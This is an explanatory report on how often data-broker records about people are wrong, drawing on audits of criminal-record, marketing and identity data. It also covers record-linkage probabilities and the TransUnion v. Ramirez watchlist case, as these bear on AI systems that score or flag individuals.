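# Checking purchased personal data before AI systems make decisions about people

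## How purchased personal data reaches automated decisions

Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Retailers, banks, insurers, employers, landlords and government agencies buy from them. Some feed the data to AI systems that flag people for a closer look, score them, or select them for an offer. AI regulators use the term "deployer" for an organisation that uses such a system to make or support decisions about people. The deployer did not collect the data and often cannot tell how the broker got it. A record is one stored statement about one person, such as an address, a conviction or a score. The person may not know that the record exists. If it is wrong and nobody checks it first, the error carries into the decision.

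### What brokers sell and where they get it

The definition above, which is close to the one in California law, excludes companies that sell data only about their own customers, even when the data reach the same buyers as a broker's data. United States law has no single definition of a data broker, as Sherman (2021) notes in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on US Individuals*, and the definitions in California and Vermont let many firms that trade in personal data avoid registering as brokers.

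Broker data is used mainly for marketing, according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), a study of brokers under California law. Marketing brokers such as Acxiom and Epsilon sell lists of likely customers, or add details to the lists a company already has. People-search services sell a profile of a named person, cheaply, to anyone who asks; attackers have used such profiles to track American political and legal officials they killed or tried to kill. Background-check companies report on applicants to employers and landlords. Identity and fraud services help a bank or an insurer decide whether applicants are who they claim to be. Location brokers sell data on phones' movements, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a $160 sale of a week's data on visits to and from a clinic run by Planned Parenthood, the reproductive health organisation.

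One firm may do several of these things. Acxiom, mainly a marketing broker, also sells what it calls identity resolution, which means matching different records that describe the same person.

Acxiom's *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices*, in force since June 2026, lists the company's sources. The public records it uses are property deeds and tax assessments, professional licences and, where the law allows, voter records. An older list from the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, adds hunting, fishing and firearms licences. Acxiom gets the rest from companies it describes as other data brokers. They supply demographic data, survey answers, summaries of purchases, telephone company data, and identifying details from credit bureaus. Acxiom collects nothing for these products from the people in its files, except through surveys it uses to build its own models. Experian (2026) likewise describes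 gathering information on consumers' buying decisions from third parties. Acxiom also lists data brokers among its customers, so a record can pass through several firms before a deployer buys it, and could return to a firm that has already sold it.

Apps are the other big source. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), describes a hypothetical but realistic case. A company writes a software development kit, which is ready-made code that other firms build into their apps. The code collects the locations of the phones it runs on. The company matches each location to shops within 500 feet and sells those shops the names and contact details of people who have been nearby. A startup building a chatbot then buys data from the same company.

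### The size of the market

The best public count of data brokers comes from California, where any firm that acted as a broker in one year must register by the end of the following January. CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* for 2026 therefore covers firms active in 2025. It lists more than 500, including General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). The 2026 registry was the first for which brokers had to disclose whether they sell data to governments, police, foreign actors or developers of generative AI.

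About 110 data brokers reported collecting precise geolocation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *The 33 Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors* reports that 33 brokers, some of which may be among those 110, told the state they had sold data to, or shared it with, actors in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Thirty-two brokers sell to generative AI developers, according to *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

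The 32 firms are about 6% of the registry, but that share doesn't account for their size, and a single broker with a file on nearly every adult matters more than thirty minor ones. The question on the form also covers only generative AI, so the count leaves out sales to banks for fraud models and to insurers for pricing models, which are the systems that make decisions about individuals.

The registry has gaps too. In May 2026, Michael Macko, who helps run enforcement at CalPrivacy, told the agency's board that he was not convinced every broker had registered (Bloomberg Government, *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers*, 2026). A year earlier, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* had combined five state registries and found more than 750 names. Brokers fill in the registration form themselves. CalPrivacy has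 warned that some of their answers are incorrect, and an error can cost a broker $200 for each day it goes uncorrected.

Dollar estimates of the industry are much less reliable than these counts. Gueorguieva and colleagues repeat a projection from another publication that the industry will be worth $462 billion by 2031. At a 2013 U.S. Senate hearing, published as *Senate Hearing 113-693*, a speaker put its 2012 revenue at $156 billion. These figures do not show a trend, because the first is a forecast of the industry's value and the second is a claim about one year's revenue. There is also no agreed definition of a broker, so any total depends on which firms the estimator included.

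### Observed records and inferred attributes

Brokers sell some data that somebody observed and recorded, such as a house sale, a purchase, or a phone's coordinates. They infer the rest by predicting it from other data. In CalPrivacy's hypothetical case, the phone's position is observed, and its owner's interest in the shop 500 feet away is inferred from it. That inference could be wrong, since the owner may only have been waiting for a bus.

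An observed record can be out of date, copied incorrectly, or filed under the wrong person. An inferred attribute can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. For example, The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026) describes how brokers model income and wealth from where a person lives, what the person has bought before, and what similar consumers are worth. A student who rents a room on an expensive street may be classified as wealthy.

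*Who's buying your personal data*, an investigation The Markup published with CalMatters and Consumer Reports in September 2026, showed more clearly how much of a broker's file is inference. Consumer Reports had encouraged people to request their files from brokers under new state privacy laws, and more than 100 files came back. In the Acxiom files that reporters reviewed, the company made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. It estimated people's alcohol use, their children's ages, their body mass index percentile and whether they were short of food, and scored each person out of 100 on how likely they were to shop for a Tesla Cybertruck.

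Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon, received 58 pages covering her supposed income, jobs, education, shopping and charitable giving, along with the coordinates Acxiom had for her home. She told the reporters that much of it was incorrect. Another person's report contained six different guesses at their age. These cases don't give an error rate, because Reed was judging a single file and the people who asked for their data are not a random sample of the public. A third of brokers also failed to fulfil requests, according to Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*.

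The files are firmer evidence about buyers. Oregon and Minnesota require companies to disclose which firms they sell a person's data to, and the Acxiom files named more than 100, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, and the drug company Janssen. A purchase does not show how the data will be used, though, and an insurer may want it only to choose whom to send advertisements. Acxiom states that it does no profiling or automated decision-making to further decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that contracts govern what its clients do with the data. This does not establish whether the buyers keep marketing data out of such decisions. Sherman told The Record, a news site, that health insurers and researchers often buy profiles of this kind, including the inferences in them, to study the social causes of ill health.

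In the same notice, Acxiom writes that its marketing products contain nothing that identifies or reveals a person's physical or mental health condition. Yet its files held a body mass estimate and the likelihood that someone would get a mammogram. The statement is consistent with those files only if guesses about a person's health don't count as health information. A buyer who trusts the broker's description could load such guesses into a model without knowing it.

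### Where the data enter an AI system

Bought data can go into a system while developers are training it, or later, when the system is deciding about somebody.

Developers train a model on a large number of past examples, which can come from purchased records. Acxiom's notice allows for using data on US individuals and households to train, calibrate and optimise AI models. Little is known about what generative AI developers do with the data they buy, and Stanford HAI notes that no rule requires them to disclose it in any detail. One wrong record does little harm at this stage because the model learns from so many others, but many errors in the same direction can skew the model. If a broker underestimates incomes in certain neighbourhoods, a model trained on those estimates will underrate the people who live there, including people on whom the broker holds no record.

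When an AI system makes a decision about someone, it uses that person's record, so an error in the record is not averaged out across other people's data. A developer can learn a good deal about training data by auditing a sample, but a deployer about to refuse someone needs to check that person's record. This is harder when the record includes an inferred attribute, which is itself the output of the broker's model. A deployer who feeds the attribute into a second model carries over any mistakes the broker's model made, and usually cannot inspect that model.

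The final output is usually a flag, a score or a list of people to target. A flag marks someone for a further step. For example, a lender might compare the address on a loan application with the one a broker holds and send any mismatch to its fraud team.

General Motors (GM) sold its customers' driving data, without their consent, to two brokers, which built risk-scoring products for car insurers. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that, after the sales came to light in 2024, many customers turned out to have lost cover or paid higher premiums because of such scores. GM later settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and is barred from selling individual customers' data for five years.

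Targeting means choosing whom to approach, and so whom to leave out. Acxiom, for example, predicts how likely a person is to respond to an offer to consolidate a student loan. A lender that buys this prediction can send the offer only to people above some cut-off, and those below it never learn of it. Nathalie Maréchal of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in The Record that targeting can shut people out of important opportunities. She also raised the case of police who receive inaccurate information about someone they are investigating, where an error can do far more harm than a missed offer.

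### What counts as an error

An auditor can call a record wrong only by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the source the auditor treats as correct, such as a court file or the person's own answer. A false positive is a record or flag that attributes something untrue to a person. A false negative is a missing record or flag for something that is true of the person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer screens 1,000 applicants for convictions, and court files show that 50 of them have one. The broker reports convictions for 60 people. The court files confirm 45 of these, and the other 15 are false positives. The 5 people whose convictions the broker missed are false negatives. The broker can truthfully advertise that it wrongly reported fewer than 2% of the people with no conviction (15 of 950). But 25% of the conviction reports the employer receives are wrong (15 of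 60). Both percentages count the same 15 people, so anyone who quotes an error rate has to say which group it is a percentage of.

Complaints are a poor guide to how often searches report convictions wrongly or miss them. Someone refused a job over a wrongly reported conviction may complain if the employer explains the refusal, but nobody complains about a conviction that the search missed.

Many inferred attributes are even harder to audit, because a single outcome cannot show whether a prediction was accurate. If a broker gives someone a score of 80 out of 100 for buying a certain car and the person does not buy it, the score may still have been reasonable. An auditor can only test calibration, which means checking whether about 80% of the people who scored 80 bought the car. This test assumes that 80 is a probability, but it may only mean that the person ranks above someone who scored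 79.

A buyer therefore has more to settle than whether the data are "accurate". Take one line in a tenant-screening report, an eviction from 2023 under the applicant's name. The landlord, or whoever runs the screening system, has to ask:

1. Is it true that a court ordered this eviction, and how often are records of this sort wrong?
2. Does the record belong to this applicant, or to somebody with a similar name?
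3. Where did it come from, and who handled it between the court and the landlord?
4. Did anyone alter it on the way?
5. If a second broker reports the same eviction, did that broker find it independently or copy it?
6. Supposing the record is true, does it support refusing this tenancy?
7. How much of this checking is enough before the landlord acts?
8. If the record is wrong and the applicant loses the home, who is liable under American, European or British law, and would the rules that regulators have proposed change the answer?

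## How often broker records are wrong

Published audits of broker data have found error rates ranging from 1–2% for house sale prices to 87% for links between internet addresses and homes. The rates vary this much because the auditors looked at different products and counted different things.

### What an accuracy figure measures

Accuracy is the share of a broker's records that match the ground truth, while coverage is the share of people or events the broker has any record of. A broker's records can all be accurate even if it has none for a quarter of the population. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026), an audit of property data, found that coverage errors affected 12 to 15% of house sales, while wrong prices affected only 1 to 2%.

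A record is current if it is still true today, so a correct address stops being current when the person moves. A record's precision is how specific it is. A broker that gives someone's age as "25 to 54" will be right more often than one that gives it as 34, but the buyer learns less.

A figure such as "95% accurate" also means little until the buyer knows what the broker counted. Suppose a broker holds ten fields on each of 100 people, and 95% of the 1,000 fields are accurate. The 50 wrong fields could be spread across 50 people, so that half of the files contain an error, or they could all be in five people's files. A deployer that makes decisions about individuals needs to know how many people have errors in their files, as well as how many fields are wrong, because one wrong field can be enough for a refusal.

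### Criminal records

In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), Lageson and Stewart audited the kind of data that employers and landlords use to make decisions. They studied 101 people in New Jersey who had each faced at least one criminal charge. They treated the state's own records, which tie charges to a person by fingerprints, as correct and checked two reports on each person against them. One came from a background-check company covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the US law on reports used to decide about credit, jobs, housing and insurance. The other came from a people-search service, which that law does not regulate.

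The published abstract counts people. Accurso, in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, gives the study's counts of individual charges.

| | Regulated check | People-search report |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missed, out of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
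| Charges reported that the state record lacks | 472 (42% of those reported) | 715 (73% of those reported) |

Going by people, the regulated check looks no better than the people-search report. Going by charges, it is much better, though still poor: about two in five of the charges on it were not in the state record. (The 42% follows from the other counts. The regulated checks included 651 of the official charges and 472 others.)

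A few people's reports can greatly change the charge counts. One participant had two drug charges on the state record, and the regulated check added 78 more, including armed robbery and arson. That one report accounts for about a sixth of the false charges on the regulated checks. Stewart, quoted in the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, blamed companies for linking records by names and birth dates, which can combine two people's records.

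Some reports listed a real charge but left out how the case ended. An employer who sees no outcome may assume the case is still open. Prosecutors charged one woman with attempted murder after a minor car accident with a police officer, and a judge dismissed the charge. Her regulated background check still showed two counts of attempted murder, and she told the researchers that employers and landlords routinely turned her down.

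These rates don't apply to job applicants in general. Legal aid organisations referred the participants, and people often go to legal aid because a record is already causing them trouble. Everyone in the sample had a record, so the study cannot show how often a check wrongly reports a conviction for someone who has never been charged, which is the error most applicants have to fear. The study also covers only New Jersey, whose record omits charges from other states, so a genuine charge from elsewhere could count as a false positive. Clerical mistakes in the state record would also distort the results.

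### Marketing profiles

Marketing data consists largely of inferred attributes, so an auditor has to check whether a broker's labels are more accurate than guesses. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers. A segment is a group of web users that a broker has given the same label, such as "male" or "interested in travel". Brokers attach these labels to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser.

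In late 2016 the researchers found labelled cookies that belonged to members of a survey panel and compared each label with what the member had told the panel. They reported the hit rate, which is the share of people with a label whom it described correctly. A hit rate is informative only when compared with the base rate, which is how common the attribute is overall.

| Label | Brokers tested | Average hit rate | Base rate |
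|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 14 | 42% | 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 11 | 24% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 26% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 73% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82% | 48% |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87% | 67% |

A label with a lower hit rate can be more informative. "Interested in sport" had the highest hit rate, at 87%, but improved on a random pick by only 30% because most people follow or play some sport. "Aged 35–44" was right only one time in three but improved on a random pick by 77%.

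Brokers' hit rates for sex ran from 26% to 63%. Shared computers were part of the problem, as the average was 37% in households with children and 51% in those without. This result attracted the most attention because it suggests that brokers do worse than a coin toss, but that comparison is weaker than it looks, since the 50% is for the general population and the hit rates are for members of one panel. If the panel had more women than men, a random pick from it would also find a man less than half of the time. The base rates for interests are even rougher; for example, the one for travel is the share of Australians who hold a passport.

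Neumann and colleagues also ran an advertising campaign aimed at men aged 25 to 54, using six platforms that chose the brokers and websites themselves. In this campaign, 59% of the ads reached men in that age range, compared with 24% when the researchers tested the brokers' labels directly. They could only speculate about why the rates differed. They could not measure false negatives, because a cookie without the label "interested in sport" may belong to someone who dislikes sport or to someone the broker knows nothing about.

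In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2019), Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues asked volunteers whether brokers' data about them was correct. At the time, Facebook let advertisers target users by attributes it got from Acxiom, Epsilon, Experian and Oracle. The researchers aimed a separate ad at the volunteers for each of 507 attributes, so anyone who received an ad had to have the matching attribute on file. They used a browser extension to record which ads each volunteer received and later to ask whether those attributes were right.

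Of 300 recruits, 183 finished the survey, rating 1,432 broker attributes. They rated 40.5% "not at all accurate" and 40.6% "completely accurate", with the rest in between. Facebook's own inferences were more accurate, with 25% rated "not at all accurate". Old data explained only part of the problem, since volunteers said that only 24% of the broker attributes they found fault with had probably been accurate at some earlier time.

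More than 90% of the volunteers with any broker data had at least one attribute that was completely wrong, and for the median person about 40% of the attributes were. One unemployed student was listed as a top executive. Accuracy varied by subject. Volunteers rejected 26% of the attributes about their purchases, 47% of those about income and wealth, and 61% of those about cars.

Volunteers can misremember a purchase or misjudge their own wealth. Some errors may have come from Facebook matching a broker's file to the wrong account, although the researchers thought this was rare because the match relied on phone numbers and email addresses. The volunteers were also young, with 82% under 45 and none 65 or over. There were too few ratings to rank the brokers. Epsilon had only 18 and Experian had 55.

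### Who is missing or wrongly described

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński measured these differences in Experian's data, treating coverage and accuracy separately. Until 2021, Experian ran a web service where marketers could upload names and addresses and buy further details about the people listed. The researchers uploaded a list of 35,720 registered voters from North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic voters and the same spread of ages in each group. They bought the voters' ages for about $518 and checked them against the voter roll, allowing a difference of one year.

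Experian marked some ages as "exact" and others as "estimated". In their main result, Kaplan and colleagues counted only exact ages as correct, so estimated ages counted as failures even when they were right. They also reported results that count correct estimates.

| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experian could not find the person | 18% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Correct age, exact ages only | 64% | 59% | 55% | 51% |
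| Correct age, estimates included | 71% | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Wrong age, estimates included | 10% | 12% | 13% | 12% |

Hispanic voters are 13 points behind white voters in the strict count. Including estimates narrows the gap to 9 points, most of which comes from people Experian could not find.

Age made a larger difference than ethnicity. On the strict count, Experian had the right age for 32% of Hispanic voters under 26 and for 80% of white voters over 57. Within every group, it was also less likely to find people who lived in poorer areas. A statistical model that held age, sex and local poverty constant still showed a gap between ethnic groups. Kaplan and colleagues write that a Hispanic man is 83% more likely than a comparable white man to have missing or wrong data, but that figure is the increase in odds, not probability. In their model, the probability rises from 40% to about 55%,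 an increase of a little over a third.

Experian objected that voter rolls can be out of date. Kaplan and colleagues replied that they had used only active registrations, and that errors in the rolls would make Experian look worse overall without creating gaps between groups. This reply is good for birth dates, which don't change, but weaker for addresses, which Experian needed to find people. If young or Hispanic voters move more often, more of their addresses will be out of date, and some of the people Experian "could not find" may be in its files at a new address. The Census Bureau's *Evaluating the quality of national voter registration* (2026) found that names, birth dates and addresses in a national voter file were of high quality, but that quality varied considerably between states, so it does not settle the question for North Carolina.

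Other studies found similar results. Venkatadri and colleagues found that Acxiom covered at least 80% of Facebook users in 64% of US counties, but in only 14% of counties in the poorest tenth. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests with 15 brokers, which found that better-off people are more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. The paper links this to the time people spend online and the number of devices they own. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. If that holds for other kinds of data, a deployer cannot fix the problem by switching brokers.

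The effect of a coverage gap depends on the decision. A missing record makes an applicant with a conviction appear to have none, but in an identity check it can make a real person look like a fraud. A bank that turned away everyone Experian could not find in this test would refuse 27% of Hispanic applicants and 18% of white ones. Kaplan and colleagues cite reporting that some people could not get a COVID-19 vaccine because they failed an identity check that relied on Experian.

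### Whether the data have improved

Complaints about broker accuracy go back at least two decades, but the early studies were too small to establish how often errors occur. PrivacyActivism's *Data Aggregators* (2005) reported "extremely high error rates" at two companies from the files of 11 volunteers, and called for a larger study. The National Consumer Law Center's *Big Data* (2014) described its volunteers' reports as "riddled with inaccuracies". According to American Banker's *Data Sold to Lenders Is Full of Errors*, the volunteers were 15 of the centre's own employees, and seven of their 15 reports from the broker eBureau gave the wrong income.

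In a more serious test of credit reports, the Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2013 that about 5% of consumers, or roughly 10 million people, had an error that could mean worse terms on a loan. This figure is not comparable to the 40% in the Facebook audit, because the commission counted people with such an error, while the audit counted attributes that were wrong in any way.

Nico Neumann, who led the audits of cookie data, told The Record in 2024 that the quality of the profiles many brokers sell had not improved in eight years. The newest audits give no reason to doubt this, but none repeats the 2016 test. Most come from Truthset, a company that sells data-quality measurement to brokers and advertisers. Truthset compared data from 22 providers with a research panel of 1.4 million people and found an average error rate of 55% across 25 demographic categories, according to Digiday's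 *Future of TV Briefing*. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes sex, which a guess gets right half the time, with narrower attributes such as owning a pet.

Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) tested whether six data brokers could link an internet (IP) address to the right household. Truthset trained a model on samples of customer records from two internet providers and an online television service, then used it to score the brokers' links, so the results are estimates. On average, 13% of the links to postal addresses were right, as were 16% of the links to email addresses. The best broker got 18% of the postal links right and the worst got 4%. This task is unusually hard because internet providers keep reassigning IP addresses. But when a broker links an address to the wrong household, anything it infers from browsing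 on that connection describes a different household.

Linking an email address to a postal address is easier, and the figure there was 51%. Truthset published that number in 2023 and again in its 2026 report, so either nothing changed or it reused the earlier result. PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* points out that Truthset gains if advertisers worry about data quality. *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers*, by the data broker Experian, advertises that Truthset ranked the company first for accuracy on ten attributes in early 2026. That ranking doesn't show how often Experian's data is wrong, and the data may be poor even if competitors' data is worse.

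*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) studied companies that find people's records at data brokers and ask for their deletion. Customers recognised only 41% of the records these companies found as correct. The remaining 59% includes records customers were unsure about, and the removal companies made some of the mistakes themselves, since they may have found a stranger's record.

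Brokers have a commercial reason to tolerate errors. Arielle Garcia, a former advertising executive, told The Record that brokers can sell a person's profile more often if it appears in more categories. She had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. An advertiser loses a few cents when one of those labels is wrong, and usually never finds out.

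### Whether marketing errors matter for decisions

Brokers answer these audits by saying that marketing data was never meant for deciding who gets a loan, a job or a home. Experian made a version of this argument to Kaplan and colleagues, saying that its marketing database is separate because the FCRA bars companies from reusing data they collected for credit or background reports. The researchers accepted that their results are not direct evidence about products covered by the FCRA.

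The reply is right about the limits of the marketing audits, since an error rate for "interested in travel" does not establish the error rate for bankruptcies. But marketing data and decision data are less separate than the reply suggests. Identity checks can decide whether someone gets a service, yet Kaplan and colleagues note that the FCRA does not cover these checks and that they may draw on the same sources as marketing products. Wu (2023), in *Comments to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers*, writes for the National Consumer Law Center that all three big US credit bureaus sell financial data they consider outside the Act. In Experian's case, at least some of it comes from the main credit database. Brokers also have limited control over how customers use data after buying it. Acxiom's chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, called the company's inferences "informed guesses" in The Record, and said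 he hoped wrong ones would not lead to anyone being denied benefits or credit.

The reply also depends on data sold for decisions being reliable. The regulated background checks in New Jersey were sold for that purpose, and 60% of the people in the study had at least one false charge on theirs. The FCRA may well have made those checks better than the people-search reports, but it did not make them accurate enough for an employer to act on without looking further.

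Little is known about the accuracy of the rest of the decision data, partly because outsiders have trouble testing it. Kaplan and colleagues feared that auditing credit, housing or employment products could break the FCRA, which allows their use only for certain purposes. Even marketing data has become harder to audit. Facebook stopped offering brokers' attributes in October 2018. Kaplan and colleagues also asked Equifax for access to a service like Experian's, explaining that they wanted to study it, but did not get access.

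## Matching records to the right person, and watchlist errors

A broker can file a correctly recorded conviction under the wrong person. Stewart suspected that this had happened in the New Jersey audit, where companies had linked records by name and birth date. Record linkage means deciding whether two records describe the same person. A broker does it whenever it adds a record to a file, and a deployer does it again when it looks up an applicant in data it has bought. The records rarely share an identity number, so brokers and deployers compare names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell. Errors can put a stranger's record in a person's file (a false link) or leave out one of the person's own (a missed link).

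### How record linkage works

Many linkage methods build on a model that two statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, published in 1969. A linkage program first puts both files into the same format, so that "Wm Smith" and "William Smith" can agree. Comparing every record with every other would take too long in a file of millions, so the program usually compares only pairs that already have something in common, such as a postcode. It then goes through each pair field by field, using two probabilities for each field:

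- m is the chance that the field agrees if the records describe one person. It is below 1 because people move and marry, and clerks mistype.
- u is the chance that the field agrees if the records describe two different people. For a name, this is roughly the share of the population that has it.

If the field agrees, the program adds log₂(m/u) points to the pair's score. If it disagrees, the program adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records describe the same person. The table shows the points for three fields, with invented but plausible values of m.

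| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1 in 25,000 | +14.6 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |

Agreement on a rare name is much stronger evidence that two records belong to the same person than agreement on sex, which about half of all pairs of strangers share. Disagreement on sex is still strong evidence against a match, because records of one person seldom differ on it.

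The program then compares the total with two thresholds. It links pairs that score above the upper one, leaves pairs below the lower one unlinked, and sends the rest to a person for review. Raising the upper threshold prevents some false links but leaves more pairs to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review for any rates of false and missed links the user is willing to accept. The right thresholds depend on the decision the deployer has to make.

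The chance that a match is correct depends on how many people the program searched as well as on the match score. Suppose a deployer looks for an applicant in a file of 250 million people that contains the applicant once. If one person in 100,000 has the applicant's name, 2,500 people in the file have it. About one person in 25,000 has any given date of birth (365 days times roughly 70 years), so requiring the full date of birth to match too leaves an average of about 0.1 people who match by chance.

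The points give the same result. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular record belongs to the applicant are 1 in 250 million, or about −27.9 points. A matching name raises the total to −11.4, or odds of about 1 to 2,600. A matching date of birth then raises it to +3.2, or about 9 to 1. So a record that matches on both fields would still belong to someone else about one time in ten. Some vendors report a match score out of 100, but a score of 95 means a 95% chance of a correct match only if the vendor has calibrated the scores for a file of that size.

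The result is much worse for common names. If one person in 5,000 has the applicant's name, the file contains 50,000 people with that name, and about two strangers among them will also share the applicant's date of birth. A company that accepts every match on name and birth date will make far more mistakes with common names than with rare ones. More of those mistakes will affect people in communities where a few surnames are widespread.

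Adding up the points also works only if the fields agree or disagree independently, and often they don't. Once two records agree on the name Margaret, agreement on sex adds almost no evidence, and because names go in and out of fashion, two Margarets are also more likely than two random people to have been born in the same decade. Twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address. Some agencies enter 1 January when they don't know someone's birthday, so two strangers' records may share that date only because neither birthday was known. In all these cases the program overstates the evidence for a link.

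### TransUnion v. Ramirez

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, spent years selling terrorist alerts based on name matches alone, as the Supreme Court described in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

In 2002 TransUnion began offering an add-on to its credit reports, called OFAC Name Screen Alert. OFAC is the Treasury office that keeps a sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on the list, so lenders and car dealers have good reason to check it. TransUnion's software compared a customer's first and last names with those on the list and added an alert to the credit report if they matched. It ignored birth dates, middle initials and Social Security numbers, which companies routinely use to check credit data.

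Shared names cause more errors when a company checks its customers against a list. If one American in 100,000 has the same name as a listed person, a company that screened 250 million people would flag 2,500 of them because of that one entry. At most one of them would be the listed person, and none would be if that person had never applied for credit in the United States.

In 2005, Sandra Jean Cortez became the first customer to sue. TransUnion had told a car dealership that Cortez, born in May 1944, matched Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. At that time the software also accepted similar spellings. The company kept the alert for years, even though Cortez tried to have it removed. A jury awarded her $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages, and wrote on the verdict form that TransUnion should completely revamp its business practices. The trial judge cut the punitive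 damages to $100,000. An appeals court upheld that sum in 2010 and called the failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible".

TransUnion then required names to match exactly and changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match". It still did not compare birth dates.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife had agreed on a price for a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, when the dealer ran a credit check. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. The next day Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The copy he received did not include the alert. He learned from a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but the letter did not explain how to dispute it. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

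Ramirez sued in 2012 under the FCRA, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports accurate. He also complained that TransUnion had left the alert out of his file and failed to send a summary of his rights with the second letter. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011. TransUnion had flagged other people too, but it sent the letter only to those who asked for their files. During those seven months, it gave businesses the reports of 1,853 of the 8,185.

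The jury found for the whole group and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages, which the law allows without proof of a specific loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The total was more than $60 million. An appeals court lowered it to about $40 million by reducing the punitive damages.

In June 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The question was who had standing, meaning the concrete injury a person needs to sue in federal court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the 1,853 people had standing because sending a business a false terrorist alert resembles defamation. TransUnion had argued that "potential match" was not literally false, but the majority answered that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist.

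The other 6,332 people could not recover damages. Kavanaugh compared their alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. These people argued that TransUnion could have sent the alerts out at any time. The majority held that a risk of future harm does not on its own entitle anyone to damages, though someone who faces a serious and imminent risk can ask a court to prevent the harm. Only Ramirez had standing over the faulty mailings, because nobody had shown that any other member of the group even opened them.

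The 6,332 had a better argument, based on dates. Their claim covered 46 months, but the agreed count of reports sent to businesses covered only seven. People also tend to ask for their credit files when they are about to borrow or buy something, so lenders had probably seen many of the other alerts. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but held that the lawyers should have contacted these people and proved it. TransUnion had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the whole class in seven months, so the number of people whose reports it sent out over 46 months was probably much higher than 1,853.

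Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the court's three liberal justices, objected that Congress had already decided that such errors deserve a remedy. Under the ruling, people who learn that a broker has wrongly flagged them may have no claim for damages in federal court until a business receives the flag, and by then they may have lost the car, the job or the flat.

The Court did not approve of matching by name alone. The majority assumed, without deciding, that TransUnion had broken the law, and Kavanaugh found it unsurprising that the product produced many false positives. Checking full birth dates would have prevented nearly all of them, provided that the Treasury list gave one for every entry. Two birth dates have a 1 in 25,000 chance of matching by accident, so fewer than one of the 8,185 alerts would be expected to remain.

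That check would also have missed some listed people. If 3% of birth dates are wrong in one file or the other, requiring them to agree would miss 3% of the listed people whose names match. A business that deals with a listed person may break the law, while one that turns away someone flagged by mistake usually loses only a sale, so both the seller and the buyer of alerts have reason to prefer too many flags. Having a person review name matches with conflicting or missing birth dates would avoid most of the false alerts without automatically discarding the true ones.

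### Two different errors on a watchlist

A watchlist is a list of people to be screened, stopped or refused. The US terrorist watchlist is much larger than a sanctions list a business might check, and its contents are secret. Agencies use it at airports and in decisions on passports, visas, security clearances and firearms purchases, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office. Police who stop a driver are also told of a possible match, and are instructed to approach the person with caution and contact the Threat Screening Center, the FBI-run office that maintains the list.

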